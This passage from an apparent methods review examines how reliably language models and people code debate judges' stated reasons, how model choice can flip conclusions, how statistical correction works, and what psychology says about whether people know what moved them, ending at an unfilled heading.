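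More recent models do better. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, average alpha was 0.61 among the humans and between 0.47 and 0.64 between the humans and every model except the oldest. On the other seven, it was 0.28 among the humans and between 0.29 and 0.44 between the humans and those same models. The models also did worse on texts that the humans disagreed about. In the first group of tasks, they matched one human coder about 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed, and 66 percent when the other two disagreed.

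In these results, the newer models did roughly as well as attentive people who had read a codebook once. The humans had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The tasks were also yes-or-no questions about political texts, rather than a set of overlapping codes for judges' reasons.

Evidence from survey answers supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5 and human coders devised their own categories and sorted answers into them. On a chance-adjusted index of how similarly two coders group the same answers, people scored 0.68 with each other and 0.61 with GPT-5. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) tested six open models, which came closer than people to the reference codes on short sentences but did worse on long and difficult ones. Most judges write only a sentence or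 two, which should suit a model, but even a short reason can be difficult to code, such as "that is what their side always says."

The instructions also affect how well a model codes. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on coding the emotion in Americans' answers about the country's most important problem. Prompts that included descriptions of the labels and worked examples tended to produce more accurate and more stable codes. A codebook with exclusion rules and sample answers already contains most of what such a prompt needs. But simpler models may do worse with a detailed codebook, as two of the weaker models that Nakamura and colleagues tested did when given the longer, clearer version.

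### Errors that follow party lines

If a language model makes the same mistakes for every group of judges, it will miscount reasons about identity, but its counts could still support some comparisons between groups. If its mistakes depend on a judge's politics, it can report a difference between groups that does not exist.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had coded political statements as positive, neutral or negative, with or without a party's name attached. The name affected the models' codes, as it had people's. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), adding the Green party's label raised the chance of a positive code by 22 percentage points among people and 46 points among models. Some of this effect may be sensible, since knowing the speaker's party can clarify an ambiguous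 sentence. But a coder who reads the same words differently for different parties cannot fairly compare how the parties' supporters reason.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones may respond less to party names. Hiding the judge's party from the model, as from human coders, does not help when the judge's answer mentions a party.

Overall accuracy can conceal this kind of error. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) audits models for a bias towards socially desirable answers and argues that their errors follow patterns, unlike the scattered disagreements of human coders. A model might, for instance, be less likely to label a reason as partisan if the person giving it is polite. Nobody appears to have tested for this on identity codes.

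Human coders' politics can also affect their coding. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans disagreed with Democrats and independents about which comments on LGBTQ+ news were positive or negative towards the community, even though all had the same guidelines. Models trained on each group's labels reproduced that group's leanings. Researchers who use human codes to check a model should therefore recruit coders from more than one political camp and compare their identity codes.

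### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Suppose researchers want to know whether union members cite identity more often than other judges do. They have 500 answers from each group, and 60 answers in each group (12 percent) actually cite it. A model finds all of these but also wrongly flags 50 other answers from union members, perhaps because it treats any mention of farming as loyalty. It has coded 95 percent of the 1,000 answers correctly, but it reports identity considerations in 22 percent of the union members' answers and 12 percent of the other judges'. The 10-point difference comes entirely from its errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that a model with 95 percent accuracy can badly bias a result if its errors are related to the variables under study.

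Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science data, including open-ended answers from the British Election Study, and had 18 models code the texts with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's codes with the one from human codes.

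Codes from GPT-4o, the best of the models, showed a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human codes showed none. Where the human codes did show one, GPT-4o's codes showed none in 32 percent of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in another 4 percent. Averaging the two error rates, 26 and 36 percent, gives a 31 percent overall risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk was about 50 percent for the smallest models and about 62 percent for conclusions drawn at random.

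Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from how researchers set up a large language model, whether by accident or on purpose. Doing it on purpose was easy. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70 percent. A researcher who hoped to show that judges vote based on group loyalty could try several well-regarded models and report only the one that produced that result.

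Some of the 31 percent reflects how fragile significance tests are. Errors were most frequent when a result was close to the usual threshold, where a second team of human coders would also overturn some conclusions. The study also treats the human codes as correct, and all of its models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) later found the same problem when it reanalyzed several published datasets. In one, changing the model reversed the sign of an estimated effect. In another, where the models made similar errors, the choice of model barely mattered.

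Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well humans agreed on a task and the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion when a model did it. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models and people have trouble with the same texts. But Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which left few of the cases where a link would show. Even a small number of errors can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they fall mostly in one group. High agreement between human coders is therefore no reason to skip checking the model on the comparison being studied.

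Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the model and prompt before they see any results and by reporting every combination they tried. They should tell readers if three reasonable choices of model give different results on whether union members cite identity more often.

### Correcting the count from a hand-coded sample

Researchers can also estimate a model's error and subtract it. Suppose a model codes 1,000 answers and marks 18 percent as citing identity. The researchers draw 200 of those answers at random and have people code them without seeing the model's codes. In this sample, the model marked 19 percent as identity and the people marked 12 percent, so the model overcounts by about 7 points. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is

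$$18\% - (19\% - 12\%) = 11\%.$$

The hand-coded answers alone would have given 12 percent. The correction lowers this by one percentage point because the model coded identity slightly more often in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample slightly overrepresented it by chance.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general form of this correction, which provides valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning. It gives each answer a corrected value,

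$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{g}_i\right),$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is the predicted code, $Y_i$ is the human code, $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the answer and 0 if they did not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the answer was chosen for hand-coding. In the full method, $\hat{g}_i$ comes from a statistical model that predicts the human code from the language model's code and other information. Using the language model's code directly keeps the example simple.

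Each answer had a one in five chance of being sampled, so every error in the sample counts five times. An answer that the model wrongly marked as identity gets a value of 1 + 5 × (0 − 1), or −4. This value offsets the four similar errors expected among the unchecked answers and isn't meaningful as a description of one answer. The model marked 180 answers as identity in total. In the sample, it marked 38 and the humans marked 24, a difference of 14. The corrected total is 180 − 5 × 14, or 110 answers, which is again 11 percent.

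Researchers can use the corrected values in a regression, for instance to compare union members with other judges. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the model's codes were 90 percent accurate. Without correction, confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 40 percent of the time.

A more accurate model adds more precision. Suppose that in the sample of 200, the model and the people both marked 20 answers as identity, the model alone marked 18, and the people alone marked 4. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, the same as the hand-coded answers would give alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the correction that lets researchers give the model's codes less weight. At half weight, the estimate would be about 11.4 percent and the margin would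 shrink to about 3 points.

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the corrections greatly reduced false positives but caused many more real differences to be missed than with uncorrected codes. Using 100 human codes alone kept false positives to around 10 percent, and using 1,000 gave the lowest overall error of any approach. A study with a few hundred judges should probably use human coders. With tens of thousands of explanations, using a model plus a hand-coded sample becomes attractive, particularly if the sample is large enough to include a good number of identity considerations from each group.

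The hand-coded sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If researchers hand-code only the answers that look doubtful and treat them as typical, they will overestimate the model's error rate. The correction adjusts the total, not the individual codes. Researchers can estimate that the model marked about 70 answers too many, but not which ones, so they cannot use the correction to decide which judges' verdicts to leave out of an AI system's training data.

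Nakamura and colleagues make the deeper objection that some answers have no single correct code for the humans to supply, and they suggest reporting a range. If 80 of 1,000 answers clearly cite identity and another 60 could reasonably go either way, the share is between 8 and 14 percent. The range is less tidy than a single figure of 11 percent, but it shows how much the result depends on judgment calls about phrases such as "experts I trust".

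### What agreement cannot show

Coders can also agree perfectly by following a bad rule, such as marking every answer that contains the word "union". *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three language models to code students' survey answers and accepted the codes whenever all three matched, which happened for 59 percent of the answers. According to the paper, matching codes show that the machine coding is reliable but leave open whether people would have coded the answers the same way.

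Even a good coding rule, applied perfectly, establishes only how people read the text. Two trained coders and every current language model would probably agree that Ruth's answer cites a consequence, even if something else drove her verdict.

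## Do people know what moved them?

Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how often people know what moved them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In some recent experiments, though, people have described quite accurately how they chose. The two sides studied quite different kinds of choice, so it matters which kind a debate verdict resembles.

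### Identical stockings and an irritating accent

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson pretended to run a consumer survey in a shopping mall. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passersby to evaluate them. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that virtually all denied its influence when asked directly, and gave various other reasons.

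In a second experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version got the causes backwards, saying that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less and that disliking him had not affected how they rated his accent. A debate judge could make the same mistake if she distrusted a debater's side, found its figures weak for that reason, and then cited the weak figures as the reason for her distrust.

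Nisbett and Wilson describe several ways in which a person can miss an influence. Ruth may not have noticed the half-sentence about her union. She may have noticed it but not realized that she had begun to favor B. Or she may have noticed both but seen no connection between them. They argue that in any of these cases, a person who has to give a reason falls back on a theory of what usually causes such a response. Most people believe that shoppers choose stockings for their quality, so a shopper will give quality as the reason for her own choice.

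These theories are often correct. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report a cause accurately when it is noticeable and they would find it plausible. A union's opposition to a tax is a plausible reason for a verdict, whereas few people would think that the position of a pair of stockings affected their choice. Their account therefore allows for judges who report a group's influence correctly, but it also predicts that some, like Tom, will credit their union with a verdict that it did not change.

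### Comparing reports with outsiders' guesses

Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people explain their judgments by observing their own minds or by applying a theory. They asked students to read a job applicant's file and form an opinion of her, and they varied several facts in the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then said how much each fact had affected their opinion. Other people, who received only a general description instead of the file, guessed how much each fact would affect someone's opinion. The two groups gave very similar answers, most of them wrong. Both groups were right about what affected judgments of the applicant's intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence.

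If a stranger can explain a judgment as well as the person who made it, we needn't assume that the person looked inward. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that both used the same method. One person can look at a clock and another can guess from the light outside, and both may say four o'clock. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) recounts how research on the observer test stalled in the 1980s, partly because nobody could establish how much introspection had gone into a given report.

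Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. They objected that the statistical tests were inappropriate, that the definition of causality was wrong, and that no evidence could refute the position as Nisbett and Wilson stated it. If people accurately reported what had influenced them, a defender could always say that their theories about the cause happened to be right.

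The experiments also measured only an average effect across a group, whereas each person described her own choice. Suppose that of 100 shoppers, 40 chose the right-most stockings, 10 chose the left-most, and 25 chose each of the two pairs in between. If position had no effect, about 25 would have chosen each pair. Position must therefore have changed at least 15 choices, but it may have changed no more than that, in which case the other 85 shoppers could truthfully have denied its influence.

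In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether even the shoppers influenced by position had said anything false. People tend to inspect items in a row from left to right. A shopper who finds the last pair no worse than the others may settle on it because it seems good enough. Position then determined the order in which she looked, but she based her choice on her impression of quality, as she said. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that people who cite the stockings as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection should be able to reveal.

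The objection defends the shopper well but doesn't help a coder much. If she would have chosen another pair had they been in a different order, position influenced her choice in the sense that matters for debate verdicts, and a coder couldn't tell that from her explanation.

Some of Nisbett and Wilson's other evidence was thin. They discussed people who tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo pill but did not credit the pill. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the limits of introspection* points out that this claim rested on unpublished data, which their paper described in a few words and without statistics.

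### Explaining a choice that nobody made

The observer test included no explanation that was certainly invented, but Johansson and colleagues found a way to produce one. They showed 80 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and gave them four seconds to decide which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, they asked the participant to explain the preference. In three of those six, they had secretly swapped the photographs, so the participant was looking at the rejected face.

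People noticed 27.5 percent of the swaps. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants noticed at most 26 percent. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness."

Most people then explained the choice they had not made. One said of a swapped photograph, "I like big eyes," and another said the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend. People explaining their real choices also talked about eyes, noses and mouths. In the earlier experiment, raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two kinds in emotion, specificity or certainty. Johansson and colleagues then compared 391 new explanations, 163 of which followed an undetected swap, by counting types of words and using a computer model of meaning. They found very few differences. In half of the experiment, they encouraged people to talk for up to a minute,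 in case longer answers would expose the invented ones. Answers in that half averaged 97 words, compared with 20 for the rest.

Someone who explains why she preferred a face she had rejected cannot be remembering her reason. Her explanation reads like explanations of real choices, so some of those may also be inventions, though the resemblance doesn't prove it. A person might say "I liked her eyes" because she remembered her reason or because she had just looked at the photograph and found something to praise. Many of the explanations given after a swap presumably described the face accurately.

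People can also miss reversals of their own moral and political opinions, which they might be expected to know better than faces, since faces are hard to put into words and four seconds is not long. In later surveys, the same research group secretly reversed some of people's answers before they discussed them. In an experiment on moral opinions, 69 percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In another, during a Swedish election campaign, participants detected only 22 percent of the altered answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and 92 percent of all participants accepted a summary score that placed them in the wrong camp.

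These results are more worrying for debate research than the ones about faces, because people gave policy arguments for a position they did not hold. But marking a survey takes less time than reading six turns of argument, and a judge who has spent ten minutes on a debate would probably remember which side she chose. Forgetting a verdict is also a different failure from misunderstanding its cause, and Ruth knew that she had picked B.

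Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer helped people recall the moment of choosing and describe what they had attended to, without asking them to justify anything. With this help, people detected the swap in 80 percent of cases. They may have known more about their choices than a quick "why?" had revealed. Alternatively, the interview may have strengthened their memory of the chosen face, which would help them notice a swap without revealing why they had preferred that face. Either way, the method needs a skilled interviewer for every judge, so researchers could hardly use it on thousands of verdicts.

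### Arguments that change on the way to a verdict

Even if a judge remembers her verdict correctly and sincerely reports which arguments convinced her, her report can mislead a coder. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) studied how people's opinions of individual arguments change while they decide a case.

In their case, a software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, for libel. Smith posted a negative message about the company online, after which its share price collapsed and it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points. Some are factual, such as whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors. Others are legal, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

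Before they had heard of Quest, students answered similar questions in isolation, about other people and companies. They then read the case. In the first experiment, they expected to play the judge, but the researchers told them to hold off because another judge was about to rule on a similar case. They rated the arguments at this point, then gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −5 to 5, on which higher scores favor Quest, and compared students who decided for Quest with those who decided for Smith.

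| What students did while reading the case | Gap before the case | Gap after reading, before the verdict | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to judge it, but waited (47 students) | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Tried to memorize the arguments (120) | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Prepared to judge it, to hear more about it, or to explain it to someone (157) | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

About three quarters or more of the widening had happened before anyone gave a verdict. The students who were memorizing the arguments did not yet know they would have to decide anything. Simon and colleagues call the change a coherence shift and interpret it as part of how people make sense of a complicated dispute. As one side begins to look right, the arguments for it seem stronger and those against it weaker, which makes that side look better still.

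Some of the change could be sensible, because the first questions concerned other companies and the later ones concerned Quest, so a student might have learned something from the details. But details about Smith's motives are no reason to think that the internet resembles a newspaper, and opinions on these unrelated points, which had been almost uncorrelated before the case, moved together. In an earlier experiment, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon changed the evidence on a single point and found that students' opinions on the other points shifted too. That is stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled what started the shift. The students also had trouble recalling how they had first rated the arguments.

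This could affect Nora, another member of Ruth's union, who at first finds the argument about driving costs only mildly persuasive. The remark about the union inclines her towards B, which makes the cost argument seem stronger and A's point about equal payments seem like an evasion. By the end, she is convinced by the cost argument, chooses B, and writes, "Rural families would lose money." She has reported her opinion of the argument accurately, and she might have chosen A if B had left the argument out. But without the remark about the union, she would have found the argument unconvincing and chosen A.

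Asking Nora to rate the arguments just before her verdict would not help much, because most of the shift would already have happened. Researchers would have to ask her opinion of the cost argument before she learned what the union thought, and asking her then might change how she judged the debate.

Engel and Rahal (2020), in *What the Judge Argues is Not What the Judge Thinks*, found that students' ratings shifted in a smaller legal case, about a speeding driver who braked to save a cat and crashed into an oil tank. The students rated the importance of eight considerations before they knew they would have to decide anything, and again afterwards. The researchers assigned 51 of them to represent the tank's owner and 60 to act as judges. Those who represented the owner came to give more weight to compensating him and less to his keeping the tank above ground, each by about 0.7 points on a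 seven-point scale. The assigned role was a planted influence, so it probably caused these shifts, although some students may just have kept arguing for their client. The pattern was weaker among judges who awarded less than full compensation. Only two of their ratings clearly changed, and one moved against their verdict.

Engel and Rahal also tracked where the students looked. How long students looked at a consideration was unrelated to how important they said it was, yet each measure predicted about three quarters of the verdicts. The researchers conclude that finding a verdict and justifying it are separate mental activities, but their evidence is not very strong. The predictions also used the role each student had been given. Without it, the stated ratings predicted 69 percent of outcomes and the eye-tracking measures only 59 to 62 percent. Always guessing the more common outcome would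 have been right more than half the time. People may also stare at an argument because it puzzles them rather than because it matters to their decision.

### When people describe their choices accurately

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on group averages by having each participant make enough choices to reveal their own priorities. In two of the studies, each participant chose between two rental homes 100 times. A table described the homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the values changed from one choice to the next. In a third study, participants chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen.

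The researchers assumed that a person gives each attribute a weight and prefers the option with the higher total. In the simplest model, the value of home A is

$$V_A = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k x_{Ak},$$

where $x_{Ak}$ is how home A scores on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else nothing. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A is then worth 0.62 and B about 0.56, so she takes A despite its kitchen. This one choice reveals little, since anyone who cared about any attribute on which A was ahead might have made it too. Over 100 choices with different combinations, only certain weights will reproduce most of what she did. Those are her fitted weights.

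Many people take shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models in which a person decides by one attribute alone, counts every attribute she cares about equally, or notes only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. The full model, which weights each attribute separately and uses the size of each difference, best described only 40 percent of participants. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone chose that way, which may have made people's reports seem less accurate than they were.

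After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used. They did not expect these questions, although the instructions had asked them to pay attention to how they chose. The correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding people who used a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Between 35 and 47 percent of participants correctly identified their whole combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

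These results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 of them, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80.

#### The observer test again

Morris and colleagues then repeated the comparison with outsiders who had a better chance of being accurate. Each observer saw all 100 choices made by one participant, reported the weights and shortcuts they thought the participant had used, and earned more money for a more accurate report. Observers could therefore draw on the choices as well as on a theory of how people choose homes. Their reports correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants' own reports. The participants knew something about themselves that an attentive outsider with the same evidence could not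 work out.

Introspection is the most natural explanation for people's accuracy, but they might have drawn on private knowledge of their tastes, such as remembering how much they hated a previous small apartment. Morris and colleagues doubt that private knowledge explains it, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the participant in traits such as age and sex did no better than other observers. For a coder, the source of the knowledge matters less than its accuracy.

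The study has two limitations for coders. First, participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight participants believed they had. Asking debate judges how well they know themselves therefore would not identify the reliable ones. Second, participants initially described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues did not analyze those descriptions in the paper. The high correlations come from ratings on a list, and someone who can rate nine attributes correctly may mention only two when answering an open question.

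#### Choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found less self-knowledge in a similar task. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and parents' ratings. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those fitted to participants' choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high-school-age children did no better than a general sample.

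Participants could not have reached a correlation of 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. In three of the studies, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose by a participant's stated weights and got average correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. They conclude that people have limited knowledge of their own weights. If participants had followed the weights they stated, 16 to 21 percent of their choices would have been different.

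The disagreement with Morris and colleagues is smaller than the correlations suggest. They compared nine attributes within one person, so a participant did well if she knew that size mattered more to her than traffic. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, so the correlation was high only if the participants who said they cared most about graduation rates really did. This test is harder because knowing which attributes usually matter to people doesn't help. The simulated people also never made a careless choice, so real people with perfect self-knowledge would have scored somewhat below 0.77. Still, a judge as accurate as these participants would often be wrong about a reason that mattered.

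#### Reporting the influence of a source

In both of those experiments, people described a long series of choices. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, asked about one influence on one decision, which is closer to what a debate researcher wants to know. On each trial, participants saw six sources, one after another, each predicting that the answer was red or blue. Each source had a label giving the probability that it was right. After choosing a color, the 64 participants in two of the experiments rated how much the sources with one particular label had influenced them. They did not know beforehand which label they would be asked about.

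Ota and colleagues defined a source's actual influence as how much the probability of a person's choice would change if that source were left out. If a person would choose blue 90 percent of the time with the source and 60 percent of the time without it, the source's influence is 30 percentage points. This is the definition of influence used for debate verdicts, expressed as a probability. The researchers had to estimate both figures from a statistical model of the person's choices.

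People's ratings rose when the sources had agreed with their choice, and rose faster for more reliable sources. Participants read in the instructions that sources labeled 50 percent, which were no better than a coin toss, were worthless. They still treated these sources as if they were right about 60 percent of the time, and they acknowledged some of this influence in their ratings even though they had every reason to resist it.

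However, the experiment had no outside observers. A participant who remembered that most of the worthless sources had said blue, and that she had chosen blue, could have inferred that they influenced her. The ratings for these sources were also more positive than the model of actual influence could fully explain. A debate judge could likewise reason from "my union opposed it" and "I chose B" to "my union influenced me," and would sometimes be wrong.

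### How far a debate verdict resembles these choices

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect how well people explain themselves.

| Choice | How many | How people saw the factors | Reason to conceal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | One | Position was in view, but nobody thought of it as a factor | Little |
| Faces | 15, explained one at a time | As a whole face | Little |
| Homes or films | 100 | In a table of nine | Little |
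| Schools | 14 | In a table of seven | Perhaps some, since one attribute was the share of minority students |
| Red or blue | Many, with a rating after each | With a label on every source | Little |
| Debate verdict | Often one | Scattered through several turns of prose | Some, on a political question |

Repeating a choice gives people a chance to notice what they keep responding to. Someone who has chosen the larger home eighty times knows that she favors size, which she might not have known after the first choice. Repetition also lets researchers measure how much weight she gives to size and other features. A single debate offers neither benefit. After several debates on different subjects, a judge might notice that she always agrees with her party, but each debate would also contain new arguments that could explain her verdict.

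Tables draw attention to the factors and name them in the same words researchers later use in their questions. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit. In Ruth's debate, the union appeared only in half a sentence. A label at the top of the transcript, such as "Opposed by the farmers' union," would be more like an entry in the table of homes. Judges might report the label's influence more accurately, but that would not show how well they report the influence of a passing remark.

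Few people mind admitting that they chose a home for its kitchen. But Morris and colleagues warn that in choices involving other people, participants may prefer not to know about their own biases, or may know and not want to say. A judge who sided with her party has a similar motive to leave party out of her stated reasons.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which made people accurate. The studies of homes and schools both used tables and gave people little to hide, yet their results differed. Judges' explanations of a debate verdict also need not be wrong in the way that people's explanations of their choice of stockings were. A judge spends minutes on the verdict, weighs arguments that she can put into words, and can usually see that a group's endorsement might sway someone. She may be most like the students deciding the Quest case, who had to reconcile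 a dozen arguments about facts and principles. Those students could say which arguments they found convincing, but they had trouble remembering that they had once thought otherwise.

Researchers could adapt the method of Morris and colleagues to measure how accurately debate judges report what moved them. Reading 100 full debates at ten minutes each would take a judge almost 17 hours, but she could read 100 short summaries in an hour or two. Each summary would state a few arguments and which groups supported each side, in randomly varied combinations. The researchers could then estimate from her verdicts how much weight she gave her own union's endorsement and compare that with the weight she reported. They could also show her verdicts to a paid observer. If the observer estimated the weight as accurately as she did, her report would add nothing that couldn't be inferred from her verdicts.

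## Do people mention group identity when it has moved them?

In a few experiments, researchers have introduced a group cue, such as a party's endorsement or a juror's race, and asked people what they based their decision on. People rarely mentioned the group, even when the cue had a large effect. They may have been unaware of the effect or preferred not to mention it. They may also have treated the group's position as information about the question, so relying on it did not seem like loyalty.

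### Party endorsements of a welfare program

In *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), 48 liberal and 31 conservative students read a mock newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read about a generous program that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and added food stamps, housing and day care. The others read about a harsh one that paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half and added only partial medical insurance. Each report also stated that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the program, or the reverse. The students then rated their own support from 1 to 7.

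| Program and its supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh program backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans. In a second experiment, liberals who read nothing about the parties preferred the generous program, by 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the programs apart.

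Cohen also asked the students in the first experiment to rate how much four factors had contributed to their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). On average, they rated their philosophy of government 5.88, the details of the proposal 5.71, their experience with people on welfare 3.33, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes 3.25.

A rating of 3.25 is not a complete denial, but in later experiments some students gave the parties a similar rating after reading a report that never mentioned a party's position.

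| Experiment | Rating of the parties' influence, no position given | Rating, position given |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, one welfare program each (54 students) | 2.91 | 3.46 |
| Liberals, anonymous answers (29) | 2.87 | 3.43 |
| Conservatives, two programs side by side (28) | 2.85 | 3.36 |
| Liberals, a job-training program (49) | 3.17 | 3.69 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Cohen concludes that the students were blind to their party's influence. But every difference is about half a point in the same direction, so some students may have been slightly aware of the influence, and the groups were too small to establish this. In the same experiments, the parties' positions moved support for the programs by 1.1 to 2 points, also on a seven-point scale.

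To check whether students had concealed the endorsements' influence to avoid looking foolish, Cohen had some students answer anonymously, seal their questionnaires in envelopes and drop them in a box with others. He also removed the quotations from politicians that had accompanied the endorsements, in case students had responded to the arguments in them. The ratings hardly changed.

In the job-training experiment, students also rated how much party lawmakers influenced other people. They rated the influence at 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school, 5.61 for the average Republican, and 3.43 for themselves. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and plausible. These students noticed their party's position and found its influence on other students plausible, but they reported less influence on themselves.

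### What the partisans wrote

Cohen's last experiment comes closest to coding a judge's written justification. In it, 49 liberal students read about a government program guaranteeing job training and work to people on welfare. About half also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. Each student then wrote a signed editorial for or against the program, believing that a campus institute would use it to inform public policy. Of the students who got no party information, 76 percent wrote in favor, while 71 percent of those who read that Democrats opposed the program wrote against it.

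Two coders who did not know what each student had read counted how often the editorials described the program as generous (e.g. offering good wages) or stringent (e.g. offering only menial work). Stringent descriptions of the same program outnumbered generous ones in 16 percent of the editorials by students who had no party information, and in 54 percent of those by students who had it. Students with no party information appealed about equally to personal responsibility and to helping the poor, while those who knew that Democrats opposed the program put more emphasis on helping the poor.

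The codebook proposed for the carbon tax would correctly code a complaint about menial work as Consequences and an appeal to helping the poor as Stated value. Cohen did not count how many editorials mentioned the Democrats, so there is no mention rate to compare with the effect.

The students seem to have thought about the program even when they followed their party. Those who knew their party's position listed about as many thoughts as the others and remembered about as many details. They also claimed to have relied more on the program's details, rating their reliance at 6.00, compared with 5.19 for the others. A researcher who trusted these ratings would conclude that mentioning the parties had made students pay more attention to substance.

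When Cohen adjusted statistically for the students' thoughts, the values they appealed to and how conservative they considered the program, the effect of the party information disappeared. He takes this as evidence that the information changed how the students saw the program, which then changed their opinion of it. But the students might have decided to oppose the program first and then found thoughts and values to match.

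Wendy Rahn, Jon Krosnick and Marijke Breuning raised the same problem in 1994 about surveys that ask voters what they like and dislike about a candidate. A voter may form her opinion from those reasons, or she may already have an opinion and think of reasons when the interviewer asks. Rahn and her colleagues concluded that voters mostly thought of the reasons after forming the opinion. Political scientists had often counted such answers as if they showed what had produced the opinion.

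### How large the effect is likely to be in a debate

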